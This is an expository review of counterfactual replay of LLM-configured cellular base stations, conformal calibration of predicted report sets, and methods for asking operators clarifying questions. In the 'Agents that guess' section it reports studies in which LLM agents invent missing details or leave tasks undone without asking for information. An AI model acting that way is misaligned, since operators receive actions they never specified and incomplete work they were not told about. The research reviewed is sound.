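| Difference from the correct answer | Replay | Re-run, "real" network | Re-run, digital twin |
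|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput, average error | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Delay, average error | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Throughput, correlation | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Delay, correlation | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Share of time above 5 Mbps | 3 points | 14 points | 18 points |
| Share of time above 15 ms delay | 5 points | 20 points | 26 points |

Lower errors and correlations closer to 1 are better. Farzaneh and colleagues give no units for the average errors, so the errors are useful only for comparing the methods.

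The replay used only a simplified twin of the network, yet its throughput error was about half that of a re-run on the network itself. Its error was also less than half that of a re-run on the twin. For this question, then, knowing the circumstances of the episode mattered more than having an accurate network.

The experiment barely tests Gumbel-max sampling. Because the requests stated the settings, the LLM had little to choose, and most of the improvement must have come from estimating the radio conditions and traffic. A test of the token replay would need requests that leave the LLM a real choice, such as the stadium request. Farzaneh and colleagues didn't report such a test for the base station.

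They also asked GPT-4 to compare the written reports with the correct one. It picked the replay's report as the closest match in 92% of cases, the report from the "real" re-run in the other 8%, and never the one from the twin's re-run. The instructions printed in the paper always list the replay's report first, and LLM judges can favour an answer because of its position, so they should have repeated the comparison with the order reversed.

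The wording of the reports may also have helped the replay. By definition, the correct report shares the original episode's randomness, including the noise that selects its words, and the replay reuses that noise. GPT-4 was instructed to consider structure as well as factual content, so a report with similar phrasing had an advantage. The measurements in the table don't depend on wording and also favor the replay, so it was probably better, but the 92% figure may overstate the difference.

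### The effect of a better twin

Farzaneh and colleagues built four versions of the twin to see how much its quality matters. In the simplest, a phone's signal depended only on its distance from the mast. The second added shadowing, the slow variation caused by obstacles, and the third added fast fading, the rapid variation caused by radio waves interfering with one another. The fourth and most detailed version had the same dynamics as the "real" network.

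The errors fell with each improvement to the twin, and most of the gain came from the early improvements. Some error remained even in the best version, where the only problem left was estimating the noise. GPT-4 also preferred the replay more often as the twin improved.

It isn't clear which version of the twin produced the main results. The main experiment's twin had no fast fading, which would make it one of the two simpler versions. Yet Farzaneh and colleagues write that GPT-4's preference approached the main result as the twin became more realistic. An engineer with a simple twin therefore can't count on 92%.

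The comparison was possible because the "real" network was simulated, and only a simulator can repeat an episode with the same randomness and a different request. On a live network, an engineer can't observe what would have happened under a different request, but can still replay the original request with the estimated noise and compare the result with the recorded measurements. A poor match would show that the twin lacks something important, while a good match is weaker evidence that the twin is accurate, because the noise was estimated from those same measurements.

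Farzaneh and colleagues presented the work at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In their conference summary, they add drone navigation to the network task and claim that the method significantly outperforms standard baselines on both, but they give no figures for the drones. Drone navigation would be a useful second case because its hidden circumstances, such as gusts of wind, differ a lot from radio fading.

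Both tasks need a simulator, and the causal model covers only one round of request, action and report. In the AgentRAN run described earlier, the LLM kept adjusting the speed limits as new measurements arrived. Replaying that emergency would require alternating between the LLM and the twin, and an error in one simulated measurement could change the next action. Farzaneh and colleagues leave longer interactions to future work.

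### When the LLM runs on someone else's computers

All three groups that replayed text or configurations used models whose weights anyone can download, so they could control the sampling. A network operator may use a model on a provider's servers, and providers often return only the finished text, perhaps with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. The operator then has no stored noise, and can't reconstruct it because hindsight sampling needs the LLM's score for every token in the vocabulary at every step. Even full access doesn't guarantee an exact replay, since the small rounding differences described earlier can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

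The engineer can still replay the environment without knowing the LLM's noise from the original evening. They send the variant to the LLM several times and run each different configuration it returns in the twin, with the circumstances estimated from that evening. If the LLM returns the same configuration every time, the missing noise probably made little difference. If the configurations differ, the engineer can report how the evening would have gone under each one and how often the LLM produced it, but not which one it would have produced that night.

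## How predicted outcomes are given a stated error rate

A single replay gives the operator one report of how the evening would have gone, but doesn't show how likely that report is to be wrong. Another estimate of the circumstances might have led to a different report, so Farzaneh and colleagues run several replays and give the operator a small set of reports. They use a form of conformal calibration to tune the rules for building the set on episodes whose true answer they know, so that the share of sets without an acceptable report does not exceed a stated error rate.

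### Error bars on a single number

Conformal calibration uses the errors of past predictions to put a range with a stated error rate around a new prediction. Suppose an engineer has predicted a cell's throughput in 99 episodes and knows the true value for each. They calculate how far off each prediction was and sort these errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 1.2 Mbps, they give the next prediction as "plus or minus 1.2 Mbps", and the true value will fall within that range at least 90% of the time.

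This works for any distribution of errors. If the new episode is of the same kind as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. With *n* examples and a permitted error rate ε, the margin is the error in place (*n* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With eight examples and a permitted rate of 10%, that is ninth place, but there are only eight errors, so the engineer can't promise 90% with any finite margin.

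*What If We Had Used a Different App?* (Hou, Cai and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to put error bars on the performance a mobile network would have had under a different control program. The operator chooses the program directly, so no LLM has to interpret a request, and the outcomes are numbers.

A written report is harder to handle because a program can't measure its error by subtraction or check every possible text. When an LLM is choosing only the next word, a program can check every candidate because the vocabulary is fixed, and *Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) applied the method to that choice.

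### From numbers to text

*Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) solves this with a program that draws answers from a language model one at a time, discards poor ones and near-duplicates, and stops when it has enough. Calibration sets the thresholds for these decisions.

In a simplified case, each answer independently has a known probability *p* of being acceptable, so the chance that *k* answers are all unacceptable is (1 − *p*)ᵏ. To keep this chance no higher than ε, the program needs log ε / log(1 − *p*) answers, rounded up. If ε is 0.1, it needs four answers when *p* is 0.5 and seven when *p* is 0.3. In practice, *p* is unknown and varies from question to question, so the program needs signs it can observe, such as the probability the model gave to its own answer.

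Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with at most 20 draws per input. They counted a generated X-ray report as acceptable if a separate program extracted the same 14 labels from it as from a radiologist's report. Over 100 trials, the average failure rate often matched the target but never exceeded it.

On trivia questions, stopping rules based on the model's probabilities gave sets less than half as large, on average, as taking a fixed number of answers. On longer texts, such as X-ray reports, the two approaches gave sets of comparable size, although the best stopping rule still wasted fewer draws. A base-station report is more like an X-ray report than a trivia answer, so calibration may reduce the number of simulations to run more than the number of reports the operator has to read.

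Quach and colleagues' method can also select individual sentences that are likely to be right, with a separate guarantee that limits how often the selection contains any wrong sentence. This would suit an operator whose replayed reports agree about throughput but not about delay. Farzaneh and colleagues adapt only the part of the method that deals with whole reports.

### Building a set of replayed reports

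In Farzaneh and colleagues' method, each replay uses a new estimate of the circumstances and ends in a report. A program keeps the report if its quality score is at least a threshold λ₁ and its similarity to the reports already kept is at most a second threshold λ₂. The program stops when the best quality score among the kept reports reaches a third threshold λ₃.

In this invented example, the quality threshold is 0.4, the similarity threshold is 0.8 and the stopping threshold is 0.7:

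| Replay | Quality | Highest similarity to a kept report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | No reports kept yet | Kept |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Discarded because its quality is too low |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.92 | Discarded because it is too similar to the first |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Kept, and the program stops |

The operator receives the first and fourth reports. If the stopping threshold were 0.4 or lower, the search would always end at the first report to pass the quality check, so every set would contain just one report.

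The quality score is the probability the LLM assigned to the report's text, adjusted for length. It takes little compute, but it mainly reflects how predictable the prose is, given the simulated measurements. If the twin simulated the wrong radio conditions, the LLM's description of them can still score highly.

The program may also discard reports with different results as duplicates, because its similarity score, ROUGE-L, measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Two reports that differ only in saying "4.1 Mbps" and "7.3 Mbps" share almost all their words. Replays are especially prone to this because they reuse the random numbers that select the report's words. Comparing the simulated measurements instead would avoid the problem.

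The guarantee holds even when the scores are poor, because calibration counts the failures they cause. But the program may then need more replays or larger sets to reach the same failure rate.

### The exact promise

The acceptance test decides whether a predicted report is close enough to the true one. In this experiment, an LLM judge reads both and answers yes or no to whether the prediction captures the key facts, such as the scheduler, the throughput, the delay and the general trends. (*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) objects that tests of this kind can admit incomplete or misleading answers, which weakens the link between the guarantee and the truth.)

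A case consists of an episode and a variant of its request. The loss is 1 if no report in the set passes the acceptance test, and 0 if at least one does. (The January 2026 preprint prints this formula the wrong way round, but the sentence explaining it is correct.) Let *R* be the average loss over all cases of the kind used for calibration. The promise is

P(*R* ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With confidence 1 − δ over the choice of calibration data, the set lacks an acceptable report in at most a fraction ε of cases. For example, if ε is 0.1, δ is 0.05, and many engineers each calibrate on their own random sample of episodes, no more than 5% of them would get thresholds that fail in over 10% of future cases.

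The error bars on throughput had a weaker guarantee, because their 90% rate was an average over calibration samples as well as new episodes. An engineer with an unlucky calibration sample could have had error bars that were right only 85% of the time. Here, δ limits the probability of drawing such a sample.

The guarantee applies to the set as a whole and doesn't identify which report in it is acceptable. The failure rate is an average, so it could be much higher on evenings when a mast fails.

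### Testing the thresholds

A setting is one choice of values for the three thresholds. To test it, the engineer applies it to *n* calibration episodes and counts the failures, *N*, where the set contains no acceptable report. If *N*/*n* is below ε, the setting may be good enough, or the low failure rate may be due to chance.

To limit the role of luck, the engineer asks how likely so few failures would be if the true failure rate were exactly ε. Each episode then fails with probability ε, so the chance of exactly *k* failures is C(*n*, *k*) εᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* episodes fail. Adding these up gives the chance of *N* failures or fewer:

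*p* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) εᵏ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to *N*.

If the true rate is higher than ε, seeing this few failures is even less likely. A setting passes if *p* is no more than δ, so a setting whose true rate is above ε has at most a δ chance of passing.

Farzaneh and colleagues calibrated on 150 episodes. With ε at 0.1, a setting whose true error rate is exactly at this limit would fail in 15 episodes on average. The probability of eight or fewer failures would be 0.031, and the probability of nine or fewer would be 0.060. With δ at 0.05, a single setting fixed in advance therefore passes only if it fails in at most eight episodes, or 5.3% of them.

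Engineers usually want to try many settings and keep the best. But if they test 100 bad settings, each with a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing δ by the number of settings, which keeps the chance that any bad setting passes below δ:

| Settings tested | Highest *p* that passes | Failures allowed in 150 episodes | Fewest episodes needed if none fail |
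|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 8 | 29 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 5 | 51 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 3 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 2 | 94 |

The last column is calculated from (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance of no failures. For one setting, this is the calculation used earlier for rewordings that all lead to the same action. Three thresholds with ten possible values each are enough to give a thousand settings.

Correcting for the number of settings tested makes an engineer reject many settings that meet the permitted failure rate. Without the correction, a setting passes if it has eight failures or fewer in 150 episodes. A setting whose true failure rate is 5%, half the permitted rate, does this about 66% of the time. When the engineer tests 100 settings, the corrected limit is three failures, and the same setting stays within it only about 5% of the time.

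Fixed-sequence testing can be less wasteful. The engineer orders the settings beforehand, starting with the one most likely to pass, and tests each at the full δ until one fails. To accept any bad setting, the engineer must first accept the earliest bad one in the order, which has at most a δ chance of passing, so no further correction is needed.

The order must not depend on the episodes used for the test, so Quach and colleagues use part of their calibration data to find a good order. If an engineer used 50 of 150 episodes this way, a setting could fail at most four of the remaining 100 and still pass. That is a failure rate of 4%, compared with 2% under the Bonferroni correction for 100 settings.

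The same guarantee covers every setting that passes, so the engineer can choose any of them. Quach and colleagues reuse the calibration data to choose the setting that best balances small sets with few wasted draws. If no setting passes, the method returns no set.

Testing more settings needn't require more simulation. An engineer could replay each of the 150 episodes 20 times, have the judge assess all 3,000 reports, and then apply every setting to the stored results.

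### Results on the base-station task

Farzaneh and colleagues randomly split their 300 pairs of requests into 150 for calibration and 150 for testing, and repeated this 50 times. They compared the calibrated sets with those from a simpler method that runs a fixed number of replays, from one to ten, and keeps every report.

The calibrated sets' average failure rate stayed close to the target as the target changed. Using a fixed number of replays gives the same failure rate whatever the target, so it was too cautious for some targets and not reliable enough for others. More replays reduced the failure rate but required more simulation.

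To compare efficiency, Farzaneh and colleagues matched the two methods on average set size and measured each method's excess, which is the number of replays run after the first acceptable report divided by that report's position. If the first acceptable report comes on the second replay and sampling stops on the sixth, the excess is 4/2, or 2. Calibrated sampling had a lower excess at every set size, and its advantage grew with larger budgets, but Farzaneh and colleagues plot these results without stating the values. Quach and colleagues divide by the total number of draws instead, which would make the excess in the example 4/6, or about 0.67, so the two studies' figures aren't comparable.

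An average failure rate close to the target ε is weak support for the guarantee. The guarantee allows only a share δ of splits to have a true failure rate above ε, but if the average over 50 splits equals ε, roughly half of them may be above it. With δ at 0.05, the average should be clearly below ε. For example, at ε = 0.5, one fixed setting passes only if it fails in at most 64 of 150 episodes (43%).

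Farzaneh and colleagues don't report δ, how many settings they tried, which correction they used, or how they counted splits where no setting passed. Without these details, readers can't work out how far below the target the average should have been. The share of splits whose failure rate exceeded the target would be a more direct but rough check. With 150 test cases and a true failure rate of 10%, the measured rate typically varies by about 2.4 percentage points by chance, and the 50 splits all reuse the same 300 pairs.

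In another experiment, Farzaneh and colleagues fixed ε at 0.5 and varied the number of calibration episodes from 5 to 100, averaging over 20 splits. The failure rate stayed slightly below 50%. With more episodes, the program wasted fewer replays, but it always wasted some. They attribute the remaining waste to chance variation in when a good report appears. The quality score may also contribute, since the program can't stop promptly if a good prediction doesn't score well.

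The result with five episodes is hard to interpret. With ε at 0.5, five episodes without a failure give a *p* of 0.031, so a single setting can pass at δ = 0.05 only if it never fails. With two settings, a Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.025, and neither could pass. Even without a correction, a setting that fails 45% of the time would complete five episodes without a failure only about 5% of the time. An average just under 50% therefore suggests that δ was larger, or that most splits produced no valid setting and were left out of the average.

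They also used ε = 0.5 to test the four versions of the digital twin. The program wasted fewer replays as the twin became more realistic, because acceptable reports appeared earlier.

A target of 0.5 allows the set to miss the truth in half of all cases. Few operators would accept that, but it is convenient for experiments with very little data, since a target of 0.1 needs at least 29 episodes. In their conference summary, Farzaneh and colleagues describe a small set that is guaranteed to contain a faithful account "with high probability". That probability depends on ε, so an operator needs to know the set size and the number of replays at a strict target such as 0.1 to judge whether the method is practical.

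### When none of the replays is acceptable

If every replay of an episode is wrong, no choice of thresholds can produce an acceptable report. If 12% of calibration episodes have no acceptable report among 20 replays, the failure rate across the calibration episodes will be at least 12%, and a target of 10% cannot be met. Quach and colleagues point out that allowing fewer draws narrows the range of targets that the method can meet.

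*MiRD* (2026) separates the two ways in which a set can fail. Either the sampling produces no acceptable answer, with probability *s*, or it produces one and the filter removes every acceptable answer, with probability *c*. The total failure rate is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*c*.

If *s* is 6% and *c* is 5%, the total is 10.7%. A network engineer can use the split to decide what to fix. More replays, a better twin or a better estimate of the circumstances can reduce a high *s*, and different thresholds or scores can reduce a high *c*. More replays may not reduce *s* at all if the twin leaves out the cause of the trouble, such as the failed mast.

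*SAFER* (2025) calibrates the number of draws by calculating an upper bound on the failure rate for each number and using the smallest number whose bound is below the target. If the bound is still too high at the maximum number of draws, it abstains from making a prediction.

Another approach is to add a "none of these" label to the set, which counts as correct when the true answer isn't among the sampled answers. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) compares ways of deciding when to add it, using 50 sampled answers per question. One earlier method added the label to every set in 24 of 29 experimental conditions. A trained detector added it less often, but still to 46% of sets. If every set has the label, the operator can't use it to identify which predictions to distrust, so anyone who uses this approach should report how often the label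 appears.

### Why agreement between the reports can mislead

Farzaneh and colleagues suggest that an unusually large and diverse set may indicate an unreliable prediction. This is reasonable for uncertainty about the environment, but the set doesn't measure uncertainty about how the LLM reads the request.

In Quach and colleagues' method, the language model generates each candidate with new random numbers, so the candidates can differ wherever the model gave more than one option a substantial probability. A replay instead reuses the original episode's random numbers, so every replay of the same variant has the same configuration. The replays differ only in the estimated radio conditions and traffic, and in the parts of the report that change as a result.

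Suppose the operator replays the stadium evening with "even if that means cutting some people off". The operator means that the station can turn new users away, but the LLM takes the phrase as permission to slow down everyone who isn't on a video call. All the replays slow existing users down, and if the cell had plenty of capacity that evening, the reports may be nearly identical. The set might then contain a single report that correctly predicts what the system would have done, even though the system would have misread the request.

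Conversely, a set may be large because traffic is unpredictable that evening, even if the LLM understood the request perfectly. Rewriting the request wouldn't make the set smaller.

To find out whether the LLM's reading of the request is stable, the engineer still has to compare configurations across repeated runs and rewordings.

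## How differences between readings are put to the operator

If different wordings of a request lead to different configurations, the engineer can ask the operator which one they wanted. An open question such as "What do you mean by 'cutting off'?" is harder to answer than a choice between results, because the operator may not have noticed that the phrase has several readings. To prepare the choice, the engineer groups the wordings by the action they produced, finds a situation in which the groups would give different results, and shows the operator those results side by side.

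### The stadium question

Suppose the engineer runs 20 rewordings of "keep video calls smooth in the stadium cell tonight without cutting anyone off", several times each. After allowing for run-to-run variation, three configurations remain:

| Rewordings | What the station does when the cell is full | Implied meaning of "cutting off" | Predicted result at half-time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Refuses new phones | Ending a connection | Video is smooth, but about 300 people can't connect |
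| 7 | Admits everyone and slows everything except video | Ending or refusing a connection | Video is smooth, but web pages barely load |
| 4 | Admits everyone and keeps a minimum speed for each phone | Ending, refusing or badly slowing a connection | Every phone is usable, but video calls sometimes freeze |

All three configurations give the same service when the cell is half empty, so the operator would have no basis for choosing between them. The engineer therefore predicts how each would perform by running it on the digital twin with a half-time crowd. After a bad evening, the engineer could get the predictions from replays instead. Farzaneh and colleagues give the operator a small set of predicted reports for one variant, but here the engineer needs a report for each configuration.

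The question might then be: "If the cell fills up at half-time, should the station turn new phones away, slow down everything except video, or keep every phone usable even if video calls sometimes freeze? Or would you like something else?" The last option matters because all three configurations may be wrong. The operator could also use it to mention the medical crew, although it doesn't prompt them to.

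The engineer should leave out the counts of 9, 7 and 4, because they depend on who wrote the rewordings and aren't evidence of what the operator wants. If the operator chooses the second result, the engineer adds that explanation to the request and runs the rewordings again. If the rewordings still lead to different configurations, the engineer checks the other likely faults in the earlier table of patterns.

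### Choosing a case that separates the readings

Programmers have a similar problem when an LLM writes several programs for the same description. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system in which an LLM writes candidate programs and candidate tests. The system runs every test on every program and shows the user a test that some programs pass and others fail. The user says whether the program they want should pass it, and the system discards the programs that don't fit the answer.

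The best test splits the remaining programs as evenly as possible, because either answer then removes about half of them. If *a* programs pass a test and *b* fail it, its score is

min(*a*, *b*) / max(*a*, *b*).

In the stadium example, if the operator can only answer yes or no, "May the station refuse new phones?" is a better first question than "Must every phone keep a minimum speed?" The first splits the 20 rewordings 9 to 11 and scores 0.82, while the second splits them 4 to 16 and scores 0.25.

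*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives an example of TiCoder. The user asks for a function that finds the shared elements of two lists, and some of the generated programs keep duplicates while others don't. The user rejects one proposed result, which shows that duplicates should be removed, a requirement they might not have thought to mention. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), the original TiCoder paper, the system needed an average of 1.7 questions on one set of problems and 1.5 on another to reach a test that matched the user's intent.

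Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method on 15 programmers. In each of three tasks, the programmers had to find the correct program among five suggestions or recognise that there wasn't one. They were right 40% of the time with the plain list of suggestions and 84% of the time when they first judged two tests as pass or fail. Their reported mental load fell from 45 to 28 out of 100. In a third version, they had to supply the test's correct result themselves, and they were right 64% of the time, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the plain list.

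People found it harder to supply a result than to judge one. In one task, the smallest number missing from the list 1, 2, 4, 6, counting from 0, was 0. Everyone who was shown 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to write the answer wrote 3. This favours showing the operator finished results, but Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people who accept a correct answer might also have accepted a wrong one. They recommend letting users skip a question because a wrong reply in TiCoder removes every correct program.

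*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that asks questions only when the programs it samples produce different outputs. It runs several programs on many generated inputs and groups them by their outputs. If there is more than one group, an LLM compares one program from each, identifies what in the description could have led to the difference, and writes questions about it. For "sort a list of elements", it might ask whether the order should be ascending or descending.

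The check flagged 140 of 427 programming problems as ambiguous, and the system asked an average of 2.85 questions about each flagged problem. Ten participants answered them, and GPT-4's share of correct programs rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. That is about 42 more correct programs for about 400 questions, or one for every nine or ten questions if the questions account for the whole gain.

Participants in both studies knew what the program was supposed to do. Fakhoury and colleagues gave them a precise description, and Mu and colleagues showed them the expected outputs for some inputs. The results therefore show that people can use their answers to convey an intent they already have. An operator who has never considered what should happen when the cell fills up may have to form a preference while answering.

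### The same idea in a router

*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner et al., 2025) applies the method to network configuration. A router goes through a list of rules and applies the first one that matches, so the effect of a new rule depends on its place in the list. An operator's request may describe the new rule perfectly without implying where it belongs. The paper's system, Clarify, has an LLM write the rule, then uses conventional analysis software to find a route that the router would accept with the rule in one place and reject with it in another. Clarify shows the operator this route and both results, and the operator picks the result they want.

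If the new rule overlaps with *n* existing rules, there are *n* + 1 places where it could have a different effect. Asking about the middle rule each time eliminates about half of the remaining places, so the operator has to answer about log₂(*n* + 1) questions, or seven for 100 overlapping rules.

Such overlaps are common. At a large cloud provider, 69 of the 237 access lists that Mondal and colleagues examined had rules that conflicted for some traffic, and 48 of those had more than 20 overlaps. On a university campus, 37.7% of 11,088 lists had conflicts, or about 18.6% excluding pairs in which one rule's traffic falls entirely within the other's.

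Configuring three routers in a small invented network with Clarify took five or six questions per router, slightly more than one per list of rules. The questions were needed even though GPT-4 wrote every rule correctly on the first attempt. Mondal and colleagues call the work a toy demonstration, and the prototype can place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list.

Their software can compare two rule lists exactly, but a digital twin can't do the same for a radio cell. If the twin's prediction for half-time is wrong, the operator may choose the sentence that matches their intent and still get the wrong service.

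*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies the approach to robots whose users can't write formal rules. The user only labels example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and, when able, answers questions in plain language. Each label eliminates every candidate rule that doesn't fit it. If each label removed half of the candidates, twenty labels would be enough to identify one rule from a million, but real examples rarely split the candidates so evenly. The worked example uses a simulated teacher, which doesn't get tired or change its mind.

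### Asking when more than one option remains

These systems ask whenever candidates disagree, even when some are unlikely. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, which sets a threshold that limits how often the robot does something the person didn't intend.

If someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls, an LLM lists four possible next steps, such as using the plastic bowl or the metal one. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and labels each option with a letter. The LLM then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each letter is that option's score. The robot keeps every option that scores above a threshold. If one remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose.

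Ren and colleagues set the threshold by conformal calibration on 400 example scenarios, each labelled with the action the person intended. Suppose the LLM scored the intended action at least 0.2 in just over 85% of the examples. With a threshold of 0.2, the options the robot keeps will include the intended one in about 85% of new scenarios of the same kind. If the person always picks the intended option when it's offered, the robot chooses the right action at least that often.

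This guarantee concerns intent directly, because the labels record what the person wanted. Farzaneh and colleagues' calibration treats what the system would have done as the correct answer, so it doesn't measure what the operator wanted. But labelling the 400 examples took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks, or 14 seconds each, and four hours for longer tasks. An operator would need more than 14 seconds to decide which configuration they had meant for a past match.

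In one experiment, a real robot arm sorted toy food according to the tastes of a simulated person, and the LLM had information about only some of those tastes. The target success rate was 75%. The robot succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% when it never asked for help. But to reach 74%, it asked for help at 58% of steps, and at least once in 92% of trials.

Many of these questions were unavoidable. If a person wants a block "next to" a bowl and is equally likely to mean any of four sides, three options would include the right one only 75% of the time, so a robot with a target of 85% has to offer all four. A weak model also leads to more questions. GPT-3.5 tended to pick the last two option letters whatever they stood for. With it, a kitchen robot would have asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for Google's PaLM 2, although the plans were correct equally often.

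Most later work tries to reduce the number of questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) reports that a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, is badly overconfident when asked directly which behaviour is right. Calibration compensates by keeping too many options, so the robot asks too often. The paper's method instead estimates separately what the person probably means and how well each behaviour fits each meaning. For example, an instruction to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side" depends on which hand the person favours, and the separate estimate makes this uncertainty visible. With this method, the robot asked less often, and the options it kept still usually included the right one.

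*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes other successors, including Introspective Planning, which improves the LLM's reasoning before calibration to avoid needless questions. The paper also proposes setting the threshold for requesting an expert's help by running whole tasks and counting failures. This suits robots that make many small movements, since one doubtful movement can affect everything after it. *INSIGHT* (2025) instead trains a small model to recognise when a robot needs help from the LLM's token probabilities. It uses conformal prediction mainly as a baseline, and argues that movements that unfold over time need separate methods.

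### Agents that guess

Software agents more often ask too few questions than too many. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites one test in which all ten LLMs asked too few clarifying questions, especially later in a conversation, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details. A network agent that does this might choose a cell when the operator hadn't named one.

Agents that stop don't always ask the operator a question. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) gave coding agents incomplete instructions for managing servers and software. When the agents took no action, they almost never refused outright. They either asked a question or left the task undone without asking for the missing information. One model asked about three times as often in OpenAI's Codex software as in OpenCode. The suggested reason, which nobody tested separately, is that Codex may offer the model an explicit "ask the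 user" tool. If so, an engineer could get more questions from a controller without changing the LLM.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* that telling a model to ask clarifying questions isn't enough. Their models either asked about every request or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They therefore trained a model with two rewards. One depends on whether the request was ambiguous, and the other on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer.

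*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) likewise reports that agents tend to ask safe, generic questions, and proposes choosing questions by how much uncertainty they remove. If the three stadium readings are equally likely, their entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. "Do you want video calls to be smooth?" removes none of it, because the answer is yes under every reading. "May the station refuse new phones?" removes 0.92 bits on average, and asking the operator to choose among all three readings removes all 1.58 bits.

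Asking about every request can also make the results worse. In tests where an LLM stood in for the user, 78.7% of GPT-4's programs were correct with ClarifyGPT, compared with 73.8% with a tool that asks about every description. Mu and colleagues attribute the difference to off-topic questions about descriptions that were already clear.

### Starting from the result

Operators sometimes know what they want but not how to ask for it. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Natural Language Interfaces* (Tolkachev, Zdancewic and colleagues, 2022), the user demonstrates the goal, and the program returns a rewording of the request that achieves it.

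One study used BabyAI, a simulated maze of rooms with keys, boxes and balls. If a user types "Go to the blue circle", the request fails because the system recognizes only the word "ball". The user then shows the agent's correct path. The program searches the sentences in the system's grammar for those that the system would turn into a plan consistent with that path. Of these, it returns "Go to the blue ball", the sentence closest in meaning to the user's own.

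In the first of two user studies, 50 people saw a command, a video of the task and three suggested rewordings, and chose the one closest in meaning to the command. They chose the program's rewording 41% of the time, one that ignored the demonstration 34% of the time, and one that ignored the user's words 25% of the time. Choosing at random would give 33% for each, so the program's rewording did modestly better than chance.

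In the second study, users saw a rewording after each command so that they could learn from it. Over the last ten tasks, the system understood 50.8% of their commands, compared with 10.2% for users who saw no rewordings. For users whose rewordings were generated without the demonstration, the figure was 49.2%, a difference within the margin of error. Users therefore seem to have benefited mainly from seeing which phrases the system understood. The system was a small parser trained on 1,000 examples. A modern LLM would probably understand "circle", so the gain should be smaller today.

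The method could still help with local habits of wording. An operator could point to an earlier match that went well, and a program could search for a request that makes the LLM produce that evening's configuration. But one evening's configuration can fit many intentions, just as a path to a blue ball also fits "go to the nearest object". If the cell never filled up that night, the example doesn't show which of the three readings of "cutting off" the operator means.

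### Restating the request

More simply, the system can restate the request and wait for approval, which takes one message and no variants. In the stadium example, the LLM might write "I'll keep video calls smooth in the stadium cell tonight and make sure that nobody is cut off". The operator would approve this whichever of the three readings they had in mind, because it repeats the ambiguous phrase.

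A restatement of the configuration is more useful, such as "Once the cell is full, new phones won't be able to connect." Ordinary code should generate this sentence from the settings, since an LLM that misread the request may describe its configuration in the same mistaken way. Even then, the operator has to notice that something is wrong without seeing an alternative.

Research on formal specifications suggests that people often miss such errors. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a set of rules would guarantee that a team won a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time on average, even though they were paid for correct answers. Their accuracy with rules written in English did not differ significantly from their accuracy with formulas or decision trees.

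Participants tended to approve rules, so they were usually right about valid ones but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right, and those familiar with formal methods tended to be especially overconfident. These errors are especially harmful when an operator checks a restatement, because its only purpose is to let the operator catch the faulty case.

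The comparison is limited because the English text was a literal, indented translation of the logic and participants had to consider every possible plan. An operator reading one sentence about new phones has a much easier job. Translating logic into English is itself hard. In *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), people with some training in logic got the English wrong in 15% to 24% of their responses. Neither study compares a restatement with a choice between results. The closest evidence is Fakhoury and colleagues' experiment, in which programmers were much better at judging programs after considering specific cases.

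### Predicting the system from explanations

Showing operators what would have happened under other requests might also teach them to predict the system's behavior. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an LLM's explanation of one answer helps people predict its answers to altered inputs. The explanations helped with news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. The LLM wrote the explanations itself, and they didn't necessarily describe what would have happened with a different input.

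*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) builds explanations from simulated alternatives. When a user asks why a car changed lanes, an LLM can rerun the scene without one of the other cars or with a different manoeuvre. In the paper's example, the car stays in its lane when another vehicle is removed, so the explanation names that vehicle as the cause. Across ten driving scenarios, the explanations improved predictions of the cars' goals by 23% for four of the five LLMs tested, but predictions of their next actions were about as accurate as with simpler explanations. An LLM made all these predictions, so the study doesn't show that a person would predict better.

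Tolkachev and colleagues' second study is better evidence because it measured people's own commands. However, it showed that participants learned how to phrase a request, which does not show that they could predict what a controller would do on a crowded evening.

### What asking costs

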